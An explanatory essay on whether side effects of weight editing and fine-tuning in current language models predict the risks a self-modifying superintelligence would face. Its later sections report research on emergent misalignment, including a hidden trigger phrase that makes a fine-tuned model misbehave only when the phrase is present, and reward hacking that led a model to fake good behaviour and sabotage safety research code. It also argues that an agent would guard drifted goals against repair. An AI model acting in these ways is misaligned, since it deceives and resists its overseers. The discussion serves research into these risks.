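# Whether the side effects of editing today's neural networks predict the risks a superintelligent self-modifier would face

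## The question and the ideas it rests on

Knowledge editing changes one thing that a trained language model has learned, such as the name it gives for the president of the United States, without retraining the model from scratch. It does this by calculating and applying a change to some of the numbers inside the model. The model then usually gives the new answer, but it may also get worse at unrelated tasks.

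In an extreme case, reported in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed a single fact in LLaMA-1, a language model with seven billion adjustable numbers, by altering fewer than one in a hundred of them. The model's scores dropped to nearly zero on all eight tasks they tried, including arithmetic word problems. More often the damage builds up over many edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) started with a model that averaged 53.47 percent on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average fell to 50.73 percent after ten edits with ROME, a widely used method, and to zero after a hundred. By contrast, a hundred edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method, lowered the average only to 53.12 percent.

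The question is whether a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would risk losing its ability to do arithmetic, or something it cared about more, while changing something else about itself. Many arguments about advanced AI start from an agent that improves itself repeatedly. If every round carried a real chance of unnoticed damage, such an agent would have reason to go slowly or look for another way to improve. But if the damage in today's models comes only from clumsy editing by humans, it has little bearing on what that agent could do.

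### Weights, and two ways of changing them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a grid of numbers W, applies a fixed function φ, and passes on the result, φ(Wx). The entries of W are called weights. The weights of all the layers together determine what the network computes, and no programmer chooses them.

Gradient descent does. Training starts from random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and a formula called the loss scores how badly the prediction missed what actually came next. Calculus then gives, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This list of slopes is the gradient, and each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

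θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this update an enormous number of times. The formula doesn't assign a function to any weight or keep arithmetic separate from geography. We have to examine a trained network to find out whether the two are separate.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on new examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. They specify the behaviour they want, and gradient descent determines which weights change.

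A weight edit goes the other way round: the editor decides where the change goes and calculates it directly. ROME shows how. It rests on the hypothesis that certain layers work like a lookup table, in which the pattern of activity that a name evokes is the key and the associated fact is the value. ROME first runs a causal test to find a layer where the fact seems to sit. It then adds to that layer's weights a correction of the simplest possible kind, a grid built from just two lists of numbers, u and v:

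W′ = W + uvᵀ

For any input x, the output of the grid now shifts by u multiplied by (v·x), where v·x measures how far x overlaps with v. The editor picks u and v so that the shift produces the new fact when x is the key for the president of the United States. But the output also shifts for every other input that overlaps with v, in proportion to the overlap, so even an arithmetically exact edit can affect more than that one fact. Only inputs at right angles to v give the same output as before.

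Editing and fine-tuning overlap in practice. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) include among the editing methods a form of fine-tuning that trains on one new fact at a time and limits how much the weights can change. They also describe methods in which a second, smaller network learns to predict how the first should be changed.

A side effect is any change in abilities or dispositions that the edit or the fine-tuning was not meant to cause. The best-known is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns one task and then trains on another loses much of its skill at the first. This is unsurprising given the gradient formula, because when the loss measures only the new task, nothing in it penalizes steps that worsen performance on the old one. The forgetting is called catastrophic because it can be abrupt and extensive compared with the slow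 fading of human memory. Developers can reduce it by mixing old examples in with the new ones. Researchers who study editing have borrowed the term. Ren and colleagues, for example, use it for the loss of unrelated knowledge after a weight edit, where no second task is involved.

Researchers who edit models usually check for side effects by testing locality, the degree to which an edited model still gives its old answers to unrelated questions. The test covers only the questions on its list, so passing it doesn't rule out other side effects. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found models that passed the standard checks but had lost some of their ability to judge which documents to believe.

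### Why an agent would want to change itself

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best human minds at practically all intellectual work, including research and engineering. No such system exists, and arguments about how one would behave start from what it would have reason to do.

The standard argument that a superintelligent system would modify itself comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He calls such a tendency a "drive", without implying a felt urge. An agent with a goal takes the available action that serves the goal best. The available actions include changing its own software, and a faster algorithm or a better way of learning helps with every later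 decision. This holds whether the goal is to win chess games or to cure diseases. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro connected the point to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

A self-modifier is an agent that changes its own weights, code or design to serve its goals better. An agent that fine-tunes itself for this reason is a self-modifier, but a model that engineers fine-tune for their own purposes is not. If an agent instead trains a separate system to carry on its goals, that system is its successor.

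The same reasoning contains a warning, which Omohundro gave in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. According to the transcript published by Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, neural networks face the same pressures as theorem provers or any other architecture. The benefit or harm from a self-modification lasts for the whole of the agent's future. Omohundro was concerned about changes that subtly altered the agent's goals, so that it would behave badly ever after by its present standards. Omohundro therefore called self-modification "a very sensitive and very important action" and said a system would want to understand itself in detail before attempting it.

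An agent that breaks its own arithmetic still has its old goals, so it has good reason to find and fix the fault, but if its goals have shifted, it would see repair as a threat, because restoring the old goals would work against the new ones. Omohundro argued that agents will nearly always protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank possible outcomes. (The exceptions are unusual, such as an agent that adopts a taste for retaliation, and lets others know it, to deter attack.) An agent would protect a goal it had acquired by accident in the same way.

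The argument gives any agent with long-range goals a reason to look for improvements, but it does not show that a particular way of making them is worth the risk. It also implies that the agent will want to understand itself, but not that it will be able to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to systems produced by gradient descent. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect such an agent to find, when it examines itself, that it is not quite as it would like to be. Small differences in what it then decides to change could lead to very different final goals. In their example, an agent might be curious without being attached to its curiosity, and might reasonably replace it with an explicit calculation of what new information is worth. People could find the result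 alarming, but it would not be a side effect, because the agent intended the change. Goal drift here means a change in what the agent pursues that the agent did not intend.

### Source code and trained weights

The people who first worked out these arguments mostly had a different kind of machine in mind. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a program that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It might begin with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many iterations. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI". Omohundro's 2007 talk describes a similar self-improving system with a model of its own programming language, its program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with.

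Suppose a seed AI found that its routine for retrieving memories was slow. It could read what each line did, write a better version, test that version in isolation and swap it in. The change could still have side effects, because some distant part of the program may depend on a quirk of the old routine. But that dependence would be in the code, where a patient enough reader could trace it.

A present-day language model also has source code, but reading it would not help much. The code is short and specifies the sizes of the grids of weights and the order in which to multiply them, so it would look almost the same for a model trained only on Finnish. A clever rewrite could make the model run faster, but what the model has learned is stored in the weights, which are billions of numbers with no names, comments or programmer-written routines. An agent built on such a network could also improve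 its tools, notes and instructions through ordinary programming, without changing the weights. To rewrite its own thinking, as the seed AI does, it would have to change the weights, which is the operation that wiped out LLaMA-1's arithmetic.

### Two meanings of recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" dates from the seed-AI picture and is now also used for something else. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. Recursion matters because it changes how gains add up. An agent that improves at a constant rate m gains the same amount in every period. If its rate of improvement is proportional to the ability y it already has, then dy/dt = my, and y grows as e to the power mt, like money at compound interest. This proportionality is an assumption, though. If each improvement is harder to find than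 the last, growth can be much slower, or stall.

In the older, narrower sense of self-improvement, an agent inspects its own cognition, understands what it finds and rewrites it, perhaps while running. In the newer sense, AI systems automate the research that produces the next model. They write training code, select data, design training tasks, run experiments and keep whatever raises the scores, much as human researchers do. None of this requires understanding how any network works internally. Each cycle requires a training run and produces a new system, leaving the original unchanged.

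Evidence about weight edits bears most directly on the narrow sense of self-modification. An agent that automates research never has to edit its own weights, so it can avoid the side effects of doing so, but the new model it builds may pursue something the agent did not intend. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that fine-tunes a copy of itself and then hands its work over to the copy.

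### Three answers

An edit can do damage because the editor does not understand the network, because the method is crude, or because the network is entangled, meaning that many functions share the same weights, so changing one disturbs others. Today's editors face all three problems, so the side effects of their edits alone do not show which of these problems a superintelligence would inherit.

One answer is that a superintelligence would understand its own weights well enough to foresee and avoid an edit's side effects. Another is that it would train a new successor instead of editing its own weights. A third is that entanglement is inherent to learned networks, so even an editor with perfect knowledge could not make some changes without side effects.

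## What editing and fine-tuning damage in today's models

### How ROME changes a fact

Most of the evidence about side effects comes from methods that locate a fact in the network and then overwrite it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle, Seattle's observation tower, in Paris. Each layer of a language model contains a block that processes every word fragment separately with two grids of weights. One grid expands the list of numbers that represents the fragment, and the other, W, compresses the result again. W is ROME's lookup table, with the input k as the key and the output Wk as the value. This way of reading a grid of weights goes back to work on memory from 1972, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in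 Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model of a different design. The edit takes four steps:

1. **Find the layer.** The editor runs the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, scrambles the numbers that represent the name, and restores them at one layer after another to see where "Seattle" comes back. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the usual finding, that early and middle layers matter most.
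2. **Read off the key.** The key k\* is the input that reaches W at the last fragment of the name.
3. **Choose the value.** With all the weights frozen, gradient descent searches for an output v\* that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris". The search also includes some other prompts whose answers should stay the same.
4. **Write the value into the weights.** The editor replaces W with W′:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

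Wk\* is what the old grid produces for the Space Needle, so v\* − Wk\* is the correction needed. C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of ordinary text, and records which input patterns are common and which tend to occur together. C⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row makes a grid, and a row times a column makes a single number. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly.

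The formula also gives the effect on any other key k:

W′k − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the Space Needle. For any other input, it measures how much of the correction that input also receives. In a toy case with two-number keys and C left out, if k\* is (1, 0) and another landmark's key is (0.6, 0.8), that landmark receives 60 percent of a correction meant only for the Space Needle. Including C steers the change away from input patterns common in ordinary text. Of all the changes to W that produce v\* exactly, ROME picks the one with the smallest total squared effect on the sampled keys, but that effect is rarely zero.

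Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store knowledge, and it edits one fact at a time. Studies that apply it a hundred times in a row therefore use it well beyond its intended purpose. Its edits also work in only one direction, so a model that learns a new location for the Space Needle may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

### What happens as edits accumulate

In an early warning from 2024, Gu and colleagues reported that a single edit had ruined LLaMA-1. They also tested four editing methods on three models and found that none could easily improve a model's facts while preserving its general abilities. They attributed the damage to edits that changed the weights too much and so overfitted the model to the new facts. Their remedy, RECT, limits an edit according to how much each weight changes relative to its old size. It kept more than 94 percent of the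 editing performance and greatly reduced the side effects.

The remedy, RECT, stopped working over longer sequences of edits. Ren and colleagues tested nine methods that alter or add weights, including ROME and RECT, on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Results at that size may not apply to far more capable systems. They also marked answers more strictly than many earlier tests, which gave the model the correct answer up to each word and checked only the next one. Ren and colleagues let the model write its own answer and had another model judge whether the meaning was right. After a hundred edits with RECT, the average score on the mathematics tests was 0.03 percent, no better than with plain ROME.

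Some methods caused damage after far fewer edits than others. The table gives the percentage of edited facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly as the edits accumulated. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
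| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 |

MEMIT's row is the most worrying for anyone who plans to make some edits and then check for damage, because the scores at 500 edits gave no warning of the collapse at 1,000. At 500 edits the model still recalled 71 percent of its new facts, and its score on unrelated questions was slightly higher than after one edit. At 1,000 edits both scores were zero.

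AlphaEdit did the least damage. It is meant to confine each change to input directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use. On the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a hundred AlphaEdit edits barely changed the average mathematics score. The average on three broader tests of science and general knowledge fell from 54.24 to 52.88 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard four-option questions, on which the edited model answered eight fewer correctly. The unedited model scored not far above chance on those questions, so the drop is weak evidence of harm.

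AlphaEdit's locality looks much worse. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 14.26 percent of the unrelated questions correctly, because they were hard for it, and after the full sequence of edits it answered 8.38 percent correctly, a drop of about two fifths. Ren and colleagues also compared the edited model's answers with the original's word for word, and only 1.31 percent still matched exactly after sequential editing. This measure exaggerates the loss of knowledge, since it counts a harmless rewording as a change, but it does show how widely the edits affected the model's answers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and an early version of Mistral-7B, sequential editing drove AlphaEdit's scores to nearly zero at every setting the researchers tried.

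The best-performing baseline, SCR, does not change the model's weights. It stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for each question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR got 84.40 percent of the new facts right, compared with 69.49 percent for AlphaEdit. On questions whose answers follow from a new fact, it scored 46.41 percent, compared with AlphaEdit's 8.56 percent. Its locality score was 16.03 percent, slightly above the unedited model's. SCR answers more slowly because the model has more text to process. Even without changing the weights, it altered the model's answers to unrelated questions, and fewer than half matched the original model's word for word.

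An edit to a reasoning model can also be shallow, changing its first answer but not the other information it uses when it reasons. One edit was meant to make the DeepSeek model name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert", expressed doubt in its written reasoning, and settled on Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the true one.

### An explanation from fragile directions

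Ren and colleagues propose that a small change in one place does so much harm elsewhere because trained models have directions of activity so faint that almost any edit swamps them.

To find these directions, they ran 100,000 pieces of web text through a model and recorded the numbers that a given layer produced for each. A direction is a fixed mixture of those numbers. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds directions u₁, u₂ and so on, all at right angles, and gives each one a singular value σ_k. With n pieces of text, the typical size of the activity along u_k, measured from its average, is σ_k/√n.

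The activity turned out to be extremely lopsided. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.0000385. Now let an edit shift the layer's output by Δh, and let c_k = u_kᵀΔh be the part of that shift along u_k. The size of the disturbance relative to normal activity is then

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

When R_k is 1, the edit shifts activity along that direction as far as ordinary text typically does. In layer 30, a shift of one millionth along the weakest direction gives an R_k of about 8, while the same shift along the strongest direction is negligible. If repeated edits all push the same way, R_k grows in proportion to their number. In practice, the directions also rotate as edits accumulate, which Ren and colleagues expect to worsen the problem. Later layers then receive activity unlike what they learned to process.

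Some measurements fit this account. As ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated, larger values of R_k went with worse locality, with rank correlations of −0.91 for ROME and −0.73 for MEMIT. But R_k and the loss of locality both grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. AlphaEdit showed almost no correlation (0.03).

The figures for single edits are harder to reconcile with the theory. One AlphaEdit edit pushed R_k above 1 in nearly every direction of most layers measured, including in the reasoning model that could still do mathematics after a hundred such edits. One MEND edit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushed R_k above 1 in only 14 of 4,096 directions in one layer and in a single direction in each of two others, yet MEND destroyed that model sooner than the other methods did. The average R_k in layer 5 was also the same, 339, for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.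 These methods calculate their edits differently and should not shift a layer by identical amounts, so the measurement may reflect something besides the edits.

Ren and colleagues call their account "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". It assumes that the faint directions exist, that each edit is small, and that the directions stay roughly fixed for a while. It measures how fragile a faint direction is but doesn't show that the direction carries anything useful. A large R_k in a direction that no later layer uses would be harmless. A related explanation, that networks pack many features into overlapping directions, concerns what the directions mean as well as how strong they are.

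### Continued training and gentler edits

If changing weights were dangerous in itself, other ways of teaching a model the same facts should do similar harm. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods directly by teaching five models 283 findings about cancer treatments from 2025 onwards, such as one drug combination proving inferior to another, in 48 weekly batches. Each finding came with a question about a different condition from the same group of cancers, to check whether the models had kept related knowledge. Separate tests covered general abilities.

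The table averages their results over the five models. The last three rows are forms of continued training. LoRA-Merge and O-LoRA train small additions to the weights, and SEEKR also replays old examples.

| Method | Change on taught findings (points) | Change on nearby knowledge (points) | Relative loss of general competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −10.3 | −37.8 | 78.7% |
| MEMIT | +20.8 | −27.3 | 35.5% |
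| LoRA-Merge | +51.2 | −6.4 | 5.3% |
| O-LoRA | +62.6 | −6.3 | 5.1% |
| SEEKR | +64.3 | −4.2 | 3.5% |

Continued training damaged the models far less than editing did, even though it taught them far more. The averages understate this advantage, because almost all of the harm that training did to nearby knowledge occurred in one model, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. In the other four, no training method caused a loss of more than 1.4 points. However, later batches of training overwrote earlier ones, and accuracy on findings from earlier weeks typically ended up 20 to 30 points below accuracy on new ones.

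MEMIT did better in the same study on a set of evolving facts from Wikidata, a public database. It raised accuracy on the taught facts by 38.1 points and lowered it on neighbouring facts by only 1.9. SEEKR's figures were 41.9 and 0.9. MEMIT may have done better here because it attaches a new fact to a named subject, which suits a database entry better than a comparison of two drug combinations in a particular clinical setting. Thede and colleagues did not test this explanation.

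Edits themselves can also be much gentler, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed in *FisherEdit* after analysing AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit includes a step meant to keep edits out of directions already in use, but they found that it left almost every direction open and that switching it off barely changed the results. AlphaEdit's stability came mostly from an ordinary penalty on the size of each change, multiplied by a setting λ. When λ was very small, the changes grew by many orders of magnitude and performance collapsed. Making the original step stricter protected neighbouring facts but made the new facts harder to teach, because the blocked directions also held information that the edit needed.

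Their own method charges more for changing some weights than others. It adds this penalty to the editing calculation:

λ Σ F_ij Δ_ij²

Here Δ_ij is the change to the weight in row i and column j, and F_ij estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. To compute F_ij, the editor runs the model on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, squares the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on each one, and averages the squares. A change to a sensitive weight is therefore penalized more than the same change to an insensitive one.

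FisherEdit made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with little sign of general decline, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity reflects how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment in ordinary text. A perplexity of 11 corresponds to choosing among 11 equally likely options, and lower is better. The model's perplexity rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, an increase of 2.6 percent. This comparison leaves out any damage from the first 200 edits. Perplexity is also an average over a lot of easy text, so it could hide the loss of a narrow skill.

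Neighbouring facts survived fairly well. The edited model ranked the correct answer above the newly taught one on 75.68 percent of neighbouring prompts. GRACE, a method that stores edits outside the original weights and hardly changed this model's answers, scored 78.13, which suggests that much of the remaining error was there before editing. When Yang, Fu and colleagues replaced the sensitivity estimates with a uniform penalty, the score fell to 72.22, so even a rough measurement of which weights matter raised it by about 3.5 points.

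The three studies disagree about AlphaEdit. In one it preserved mathematics through 100 edits, in another it wrecked general competence over 283 findings, and in the *FisherEdit* experiments 99.79 percent of its edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded after 1,000. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since *FisherEdit* counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it doesn't write the new answer. The value of λ could account for some of the rest. Thede and colleagues tuned the settings of every method for every model, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their result. Whatever the cause, the risk of weight editing varies even between studies of a method with the same name.

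### Competence and goals

So far the damage has been to what models know and can do. For an agent that modifies itself, damage to what it is trying to do would matter more. A textbook agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | a) U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to each outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is how highly it ranks that outcome. Damage to competence makes P less accurate or the search for a good action less effective. Damage to goals changes U. Only damage to competence leaves the agent with its old reasons for making repairs.

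Language models do not contain a labelled U, so researchers have to infer a model's dispositions from its behaviour across many prompts. This makes damage to goals easy to confuse with damage to capabilities. The general tests in *MedKIT* include a category called behavioural preferences, on which AlphaEdit caused a 52.7 percent deterioration and continued training caused about 4 to 5 percent. A model that can barely write a sentence will also depart from its old preferences, so AlphaEdit's result is weak evidence about goals. A model that stayed fluent and capable while behaving differently would be clearer evidence.

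Researchers can deliberately target a model's values when they edit it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT2-XL, an older language model, using a phrase that describes an action in place of the name. A more troubling possibility is that training a model on something else shifts its values unintentionally, and fine-tuning has produced good examples of this.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

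In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time. Some answers praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave them about 6 percent of the time.

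In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the examples, not just on the code being insecure. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a particular trigger phrase was present. The resulting model misbehaved only when the prompt contained that phrase, so a tester who did not know it would have found nothing wrong.

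The scoring left out incoherent answers, so the effect is not just nonsense from a broken model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) separated misalignment from incoherence more clearly in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time while staying coherent in 99 percent of cases. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a larger model, a single rank-one addition to the weights was enough to produce it. A ROME edit is also a rank-one addition, but it is calculated to fit one fact, whereas this one was learned from many examples.

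These models' broad disposition changed, but it would be too strong to say that they acquired a new goal, because a model that gives hostile answers to one question in five is not pursuing anything consistently. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) linked the change to a few internal features, including one associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. So far the change has been easy to reverse, and in that study a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the model. But the repair depended on outside researchers who wanted the old behaviour back.

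### Training that stays close to the model's own behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning, called supervised fine-tuning, makes a model more likely to produce answers that someone else wrote. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 found that on-policy training damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does.

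In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new task. They traced this advantage to training on the model's own answers rather than to other parts of the algorithm, including an explicit penalty for straying from the original model.

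Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offered a measure that predicts how much a model will forget. For a prompt x from the new task, let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and π(y | x) the probability after training. The distance between them is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

with the sum running over all answers y. The larger this distance, averaged over prompts, the more the model forgot, whichever kind of training it had received. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the distance small because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. Supervised examples can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written.

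A small-scale experiment tested this explanation. The researchers constructed supervised examples that solved the new task while staying as close as possible to the original model's outputs. Training on those examples caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the examples therefore matters because it affects how far training moves the model, and a supervised method that moves the model less should also reduce forgetting. In 2026, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues applied that idea in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They showed a model a worked demonstration and used its resulting predictions as the teacher. They trained the same model, without the demonstration, to match those predictions on answers it wrote itself. The model learned new skills one after another with much less forgetting than under ordinary supervised training.

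A model can learn only so much from its own attempts. When Thede and colleagues trained models on their cancer findings with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the models learned less than they did from supervised training. A model that has never read the result of a clinical trial is unlikely to write it and earn a reward.

On-policy training does not reliably preserve good behaviour either. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that Anthropic had used before. The model learned to cheat. It also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage when asked to work on safety research code, although none of these behaviours had been rewarded. Telling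 the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider misconduct, even though the model kept cheating.

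## When a finding about weak models carries over to a far more capable agent

The experiments described so far used models far weaker than the agent in question. Getting from those models to that agent takes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Edits to present-day networks cause side effects.
2. A superintelligence would share whatever causes them.
3. It would change itself by comparable means.
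4. So it would face a comparable risk.

The damage that editing does to arithmetic and behavior in today's models supports premise 1, although the amount varies greatly with the method. Premises 2 and 3 concern a system that nobody can examine.

If a superintelligence would understand its own weights, premise 2 is doubtful, because today's damage may come from editors who don't understand the networks they are changing. If it would train a new successor instead of editing itself, premise 3 is false, and the fragility of its own weights doesn't matter. The claim that entanglement is inherent to learned networks supports premise 2 but not premise 3. If the claim is true, an agent built on such a network would share at least one cause of the damage, however capable it was.

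The word "comparable" in the conclusion may also be too strong, because the cause a superintelligence shares with today's models could account for only a small part of the damage. If bad methods did nine tenths of the harm to a model's arithmetic and entanglement did the rest, an agent with perfect methods would face only a tenth of that harm. So we need some way to measure how much of the harm comes from each cause.

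### Three causes and what each predicts

If edits cause damage because the editor doesn't know what the weights do, the damage should shrink as the editor learns, even with the same tools. *FisherEdit* got a small benefit from a rough measurement of which weights matter, which is an early sign of this.

If crude editing methods cause the side effects, better methods should reduce the damage even when the people using them understand the network no better. On-policy training is one example, because it reduces forgetting without requiring anyone to know what any weight does.

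If entanglement causes the damage from editing, better knowledge and methods should reduce that damage only to some level above zero, where it should stay for as long as the network is of the same kind.

A standard approximation makes the split more exact. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply it to a model that has finished its main training, so that small changes to the weights can hardly improve its loss on the old data. If something then moves the weights by Δ, the old loss rises by roughly

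½ ‖Δ‖² κ(Δ)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ(Δ) is the curvature, which measures how sharply the old loss bends upwards in that direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage, while moving the same distance in a flatter direction does less.

Suppose an editor changes the two weights of a toy network by a and b, and the new behaviour appears when a + b = 1. The first weight has a curvature of 100 and the second a curvature of 1, so the damage is ½(100a² + b²). An editor who can change only the first weight has to set a = 1, and the damage is 50. An editor who can change both weights but doesn't know the curvatures might split the change equally, for a damage of about 12.6. An editor who also knows the curvatures puts nearly all of the change into the second weight, which reduces the damage to about 0.5.

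No choice of a and b does better than that. The remaining damage of 0.5 is due to entanglement, and its size depends on the network. If both weights had a curvature of 100, the equal split would already be best, with a damage of 25, and knowing the curvatures would not help.

Real networks follow the approximation only loosely. When Watts and colleagues tested it on models with 60 million weights, it usually overestimated the damage, especially after fine-tuning with large steps, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

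### A lobotomy and a better surgeon

In 1946 the American physician Walter Freeman began treating severe mental illness with what became known as ice-pick lobotomies. He hammered a thin spike through the bone above the eye and swung it to cut connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Many patients became calmer, but many also lost initiative and emotional depth, and some died. Someone who had seen no other brain surgery might have concluded that an operation to relieve distress will always reduce patients' initiative.

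If Freeman had owned a complete map of the brain but still had only the spike, he could have foreseen what each patient would lose, but could have prevented the loss only by declining to operate. The map would still have been very useful, because he could have weighed the loss beforehand. With no map but a blade fine enough to cut a single nerve fibre, he would have destroyed less in each operation, but he would have been guessing which fibres to cut.

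A surgeon who cuts fibres to relieve distress, using an accurate map of the brain and a precise blade, would reduce the patient's initiative only if some of those fibres also serve initiative. If all of them do, no cut can relieve the distress without reducing initiative, though another treatment might, such as strengthening a different connection. This thought experiment doesn't establish how many fibres are shared. Finding out requires examining brains, and answering the corresponding question about neural networks requires examining the networks.

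Self-modification differs from Freeman's lobotomies in two ways that matter here. An agent can keep a saved copy of its weights, whereas Freeman could not restore a brain to its earlier state. But an agent that judges the results of editing itself does so with the network it has just altered, while Freeman operated on other people and left his own brain unchanged.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have long had to decide when a result in one kind of system holds in another. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel called the central difficulty the extrapolator's circle. To know that a model system resembles the target in the relevant way, one must already know a lot about the target, and anyone who knew that much would have little need of the model.

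Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells the example at length. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but something else could explain that, and researchers cannot ethically feed it to people to find out. They therefore have to work out in some other way whether people respond to it as rats do or as mice do.

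One policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over until somebody finds a reason it shouldn't. An example is "Small models break when people edit them, so a superintelligence would too." The problem is that this policy permits extrapolation most freely where people know least, because they have had no chance to discover the differences.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how the cause produces its effect in the model system. They then compare the model with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in important ways. This requires some knowledge of the target, but much less than a full account of it.

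For aflatoxin, the rat was a better model of humans than the mouse was, and the stage to check was metabolism. The first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified aflatoxin very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Aflatoxin also caused a characteristic mutation in living rats, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in the laboratory.

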